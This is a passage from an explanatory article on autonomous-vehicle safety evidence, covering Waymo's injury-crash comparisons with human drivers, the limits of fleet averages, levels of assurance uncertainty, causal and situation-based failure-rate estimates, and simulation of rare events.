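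The smallest significant reduction in injury crashes, 48%, is for rear-end collisions. An independent study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), helps explain this. It examined crashes of driverless cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. In the more serious rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car hit the vehicle in front. Better software can do less about collisions that another driver causes, although braking less abruptly may still help.

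### What the comparison leaves out

The human benchmark needs several adjustments, and each is open to question. Some injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark by assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would be smaller, though its rate would still be 74% lower.

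The human benchmark also differs greatly between cities. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five of its reported areas. Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and much of this variation comes from differences in human crash rates.

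These drivers include people who are drunk or in old cars. Careful, sober drivers would be a harder standard, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles they drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that, in a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the latest models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference.

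Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang found that 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes he compared, someone was hurt in 66% of the human ones and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Sending an empty car does put fewer people at risk, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Counting injuries to people outside the car avoids most of this problem. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected of human drivers.

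Jang also cites a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, which found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. That figure includes crashes without injuries, so it does not contradict Waymo's 82%. Both studies found fewer crashes, but they depend largely on crash reports that Waymo writes. Jang's results give some reason for caution about the written descriptions in those reports. When he used a language model to classify crashes from the descriptions, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that it was.

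There is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets where the cars operate. Waymo says this comparison does not establish that its cars are "safe enough", which it judges by other means before each release.

### A good average and an untested condition

A good average has a great advantage over a test set because it includes conditions that nobody thought of, provided the cars encountered them. If strange costumes, towed trucks and potholes full of leaves have been causing injuries, the total includes those injuries even if nobody has identified the cause.

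But the average can hide a serious weakness in a rare condition. Suppose 0.1% of a fleet's miles are driven in a condition where its injury crash rate is 100 times the human average, or 377 per million miles. Those miles would add 0.001 × 377, or about 0.38, to the fleet's overall rate. That overall rate could still be 0.67, and the company could correctly report 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. People who live or work where the condition is common would have good reason to object. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison is little evidence of how its cars handle closed freeway lanes, which were involved in two of its recalls.

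The average gives no failure rate for a condition that the cars have never met. None of the areas in Waymo's comparison has appreciable snow. Suppose the company starts operating in a snowier city, where 5% of its miles are in snow and the human injury rate is again 3.77. With the same rate of 0.67 on the other 95%, Waymo's cars would have a worse overall rate than humans only if they had more than about 63 injury crashes per million miles in snow, nearly 17 times the human average. The good record elsewhere therefore gives the company a large margin on the total, but it does not show whether the rate in snow would be 1 or 100.

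A good record is also indirect evidence about the system's developers. Those who have dealt well with many ordinary and unusual conditions are more likely to handle the next one well than those with a bad record. This is a reasonable argument for letting them test the system in snow under supervision, but it is much weaker evidence than measurements of how the system performs in snow.

### Four levels of doubt about one claim

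An engineer can have precise numbers and still be unsure whether they support her argument. Burton and Herd use four levels, adapted from the economist Sheila Dow, to locate this assurance uncertainty. For example, an engineer might claim that a pedestrian detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians within 80 metres.

At level 1, the uncertainty comes from chance. Even if the detector misses exactly 1% of pedestrians in the long run, the number it misses in each 1,000 will vary, usually between about 4 and 16.

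Level 2 concerns how precisely the test data determine the miss rate. If the detector misses 5 of 1,000 test pedestrians, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so the claim may still be false. If it misses 50 of 10,000, the interval narrows to about 0.4% to 0.7%, and on these numbers the claim appears to hold.

Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant. The 10,000 pictures may show only 200 people, photographed 50 times each, in which case the interval is too narrow. The pictures may also contain no wheelchairs, or the labellers may have ignored anyone they found hard to see.

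At level 4 the engineer doubts whether she understands the structure of the problem. She may be wrong about what counts as a pedestrian, or about which features of a street affect the detector. She can't express this doubt as an interval, because she would need to know the structure to calculate one.

Burton and Herd combine these levels with a scale of severity from the philosophers Richard Bradley and Mareile Drechsler. A person who is certain has full knowledge. Under mild uncertainty, she knows enough to make a precise judgement, such as assigning a probability. Under severe uncertainty, she can make only a partial or imprecise judgement, and under ignorance she can make none. High confidence in an argument is justified when its uncertainty is no worse than mild at all four levels.

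For the detector, 10,000 well-chosen pictures can make the uncertainty mild at level 2, but more pictures from the same source will not help at levels 3 and 4. Burton and Herd rate the uncertainty about what counts as a pedestrian as potentially severe at level 4, possibly amounting to ignorance. They suggest that developers require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, assume less varied surroundings, and keep collecting observations after release. The broader requirement would cover the patient on the stretcher, but it would also cover a plastic bag.

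The same analysis applies to a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers first have to define which inputs are familiar, and therefore which are not. Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so there is little evidence of how well the monitor detects them. Even a good monitor helps only if unfamiliar inputs cause a substantial share of the system's failures, and engineers may not know whether they do.

The scales rely on judgement, so two engineers could grade the same claim differently. They still help direct effort, because engineers can use them to see when another month of testing would narrow an interval that was never the main problem. In 2023, Burton and Herd concluded that no convincing safety argument was conceivable with then-current methods when the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. They also expected accident rates from operation to supply indirect evidence that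 developers cannot have beforehand. Waymo's record since then is evidence of that kind, so it does not refute their conclusion.

### Causal models of the environment

If engineers understand why a detector fails, they can predict its failure rate somewhere new without waiting for the failures. Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose building models of the circumstances in which a system can operate safely. In a structural causal model, each variable follows from its direct causes and some random variation:

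X = f(causes of X, U)

Here U stands for everything random that affects X. People can read such a model, and a program can check requirements against it.

A hypothetical case shows the benefit of knowing why a detector fails. Suppose a detector misses 6% of pedestrians with umbrellas, which hide their heads, and 1% of other pedestrians, whatever the weather. In one city, 80% of pedestrians carry umbrellas when it rains and none do when it is dry, so the detector misses 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5% in the rain and 1% in dry weather. Someone who saw only these two rates might conclude that rain blinds the camera and predict that the detector would also miss 5% in the rain in a windier city. If only 10% of pedestrians there carry umbrellas in the rain, it would miss 1.5%.

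Zou and colleagues expect their method to help close the semantic gap, analyse hazards, derive requirements and monitor systems during operation. They illustrate it with driving examples. The method mainly addresses epistemic uncertainty, because it shows which measurements would settle a question. It also represents aleatory uncertainty through the random terms. It addresses ontological uncertainty only if drawing the model leads someone to think of a missing factor, such as umbrellas. An engineer who leaves umbrellas out will get precise but wrong predictions for the windier city.

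### Separate estimates for fog and daylight

Engineers can also divide the ODD into situations and keep a separate failure rate for each. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do this with field data. The component might run in shadow mode, in which it processes real images while something else controls the car. For each situation, such as fog at dawn or dusk, a program counts r successes and s failures and computes

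belief = r / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2), estimate = belief + 0.5 × uncertainty

With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is 0.5. As data accumulate, the uncertainty falls towards zero.

Herd and colleagues tested the method on a modern object detector and 10,000 street images. The table shows how many people it found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimate | Uncertainty |
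|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks precise but gives almost no information about fog. The fog estimate is based on only 22 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, and even 45% is well below the overall figure. Engineers could keep the car out of fog at dawn or collect more pictures in those conditions. When Herd and colleagues recombined the separate estimates, they got the same average with 21 times the uncertainty, because the result now included uncertainty about rare situations and about how often each occurs.

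The method also depends on identifying the car's situation correctly. If the program gives a situation a probability of 0.8, it assigns 0.8 of the observation to that situation and the rest to the alternatives. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of putting data from clear days in the wrong group, and concluded that such mistakes mainly reduce the benefit of separate estimates. Judging by their counts, the problem appears worse for rare situations. If 1% of the clear-day observations went into the fog group, they would add about 42 people to the original 22. The estimate for fog would double to about 0.51, and the uncertainty would fall to 0.03. A slightly unreliable weather sensor could therefore make the detector's performance in fog look better, and more thoroughly tested, than it is.

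More situations also require more data. To show separately that the failure rate is below r in each of 1,000 situations, engineers need about 3/r failure-free trials per situation, or 3,000/r in total. They can reduce the total by assuming that some situations resemble each other, but then they have to justify that assumption.

CUBICS reduces epistemic uncertainty about the situations on its list and shows where that uncertainty remains. It assumes that the failure rate within each situation is roughly constant. If the detector misses people in yellow coats, and coat colour is not one of the dimensions, the average for clear days hides those misses, much as the overall figure hid the effect of fog.

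### Rare events in a simulator

Engineers can simulate as many rare events as they want. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in 100,000 miles of driving. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter 3,000 such events, while a simulator can produce them in an afternoon. If the simulated car avoids the child in all 3,000, the tester has 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 of these events. At one event per 100,000 miles, that is less than one such collision per 100 million miles.

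This result holds for the simulated car in the simulated street. Let δ be the largest plausible difference between the failure rate in the simulator and on the road. The limit on the real failure rate after n failure-free runs is then about

3/n + δ

If δ is 1%, the limit is still just over 1% after a million runs. Further runs do not reduce δ, which engineers can estimate only by comparing simulated events with real ones. Burton and Herd note a related trade-off with synthetic images. Because the computer places each pedestrian in the image, the labels are accurate, but what the images show may differ from the real environment in how it looks or how often it occurs, and unknown triggering conditions can remain undetected.

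Simulation can therefore address epistemic uncertainty about known situations, and it can represent aleatory uncertainty by varying when the child runs out. It rarely addresses ontological uncertainty about the street, because the simulated street contains only what someone chose to include. In Gansch and Adee's toy universe, a simulator built for two planets would never produce the third. Simulation is better at revealing surprises inside the system. Waymo's cars pulled away from school buses because a new prediction method interacted badly with an old feature, and engineers could have found that problem by simulating a street with an ordinary school bus.

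### Prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting

Gansch and Adee classify the ways of dealing with uncertainty by adapting a scheme that engineers already use for faults.

Prevention avoids uncertainty altogether by simplifying the system or narrowing its ODD. Gansch and Adee give it priority because it makes other measures unnecessary. It applies to all three kinds of uncertainty. A car that stays off streets with schools will meet fewer children who run out at random, will need less data about children, and will avoid any surprises a school fair might bring. But passengers going to those streets will have to walk the last part of the journey.

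Removal means finding and reducing uncertainty, either during development or after release. During development, engineers can analyse hazards and collect more data, which mainly reduces epistemic uncertainty. Field observation after release can also reduce ontological uncertainty, because engineers can discover something that was missing from their model. However, they discover it only after a car has encountered it. This is acceptable when an empty car stops in front of a parade, but much less so when the first sign of trouble is a collision.

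Tolerance means the system copes with uncertainty while it runs, for example by using sensors with different weaknesses or a detector that reports when it is unsure. Gansch and Adee write that such measures are hardly able to cope with ontological uncertainty, but they also call tolerance necessary for unforeseen scenarios. These statements can both be true if they apply to different measures. A detector with labels only for cars and pedestrians cannot label a horse correctly, but a rule about stopping distance protects the horse even without the correct label.

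Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains, so that a company can decide whether to release a system. Gansch and Adee show how to include the unknown in such an estimate, using the example of a camera that classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. They assume that 60% of the objects it encounters are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something unknown. They also assume that the camera usually reports nothing for an unknown object, but misses only 4.5% of cars and pedestrians. Under these assumptions, nearly two thirds of the objects it fails to report are unknown.

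That is a useful warning against treating "no object" as "clear road", but it depends on the assumption that 10% of objects are unknown. If the share were only 1%, unknown objects would account for about 14% of the unreported objects. Before release, the 10% is largely a guess about things nobody has thought of. Once the cars are in service, engineers can replace it with a Good–Turing estimate.
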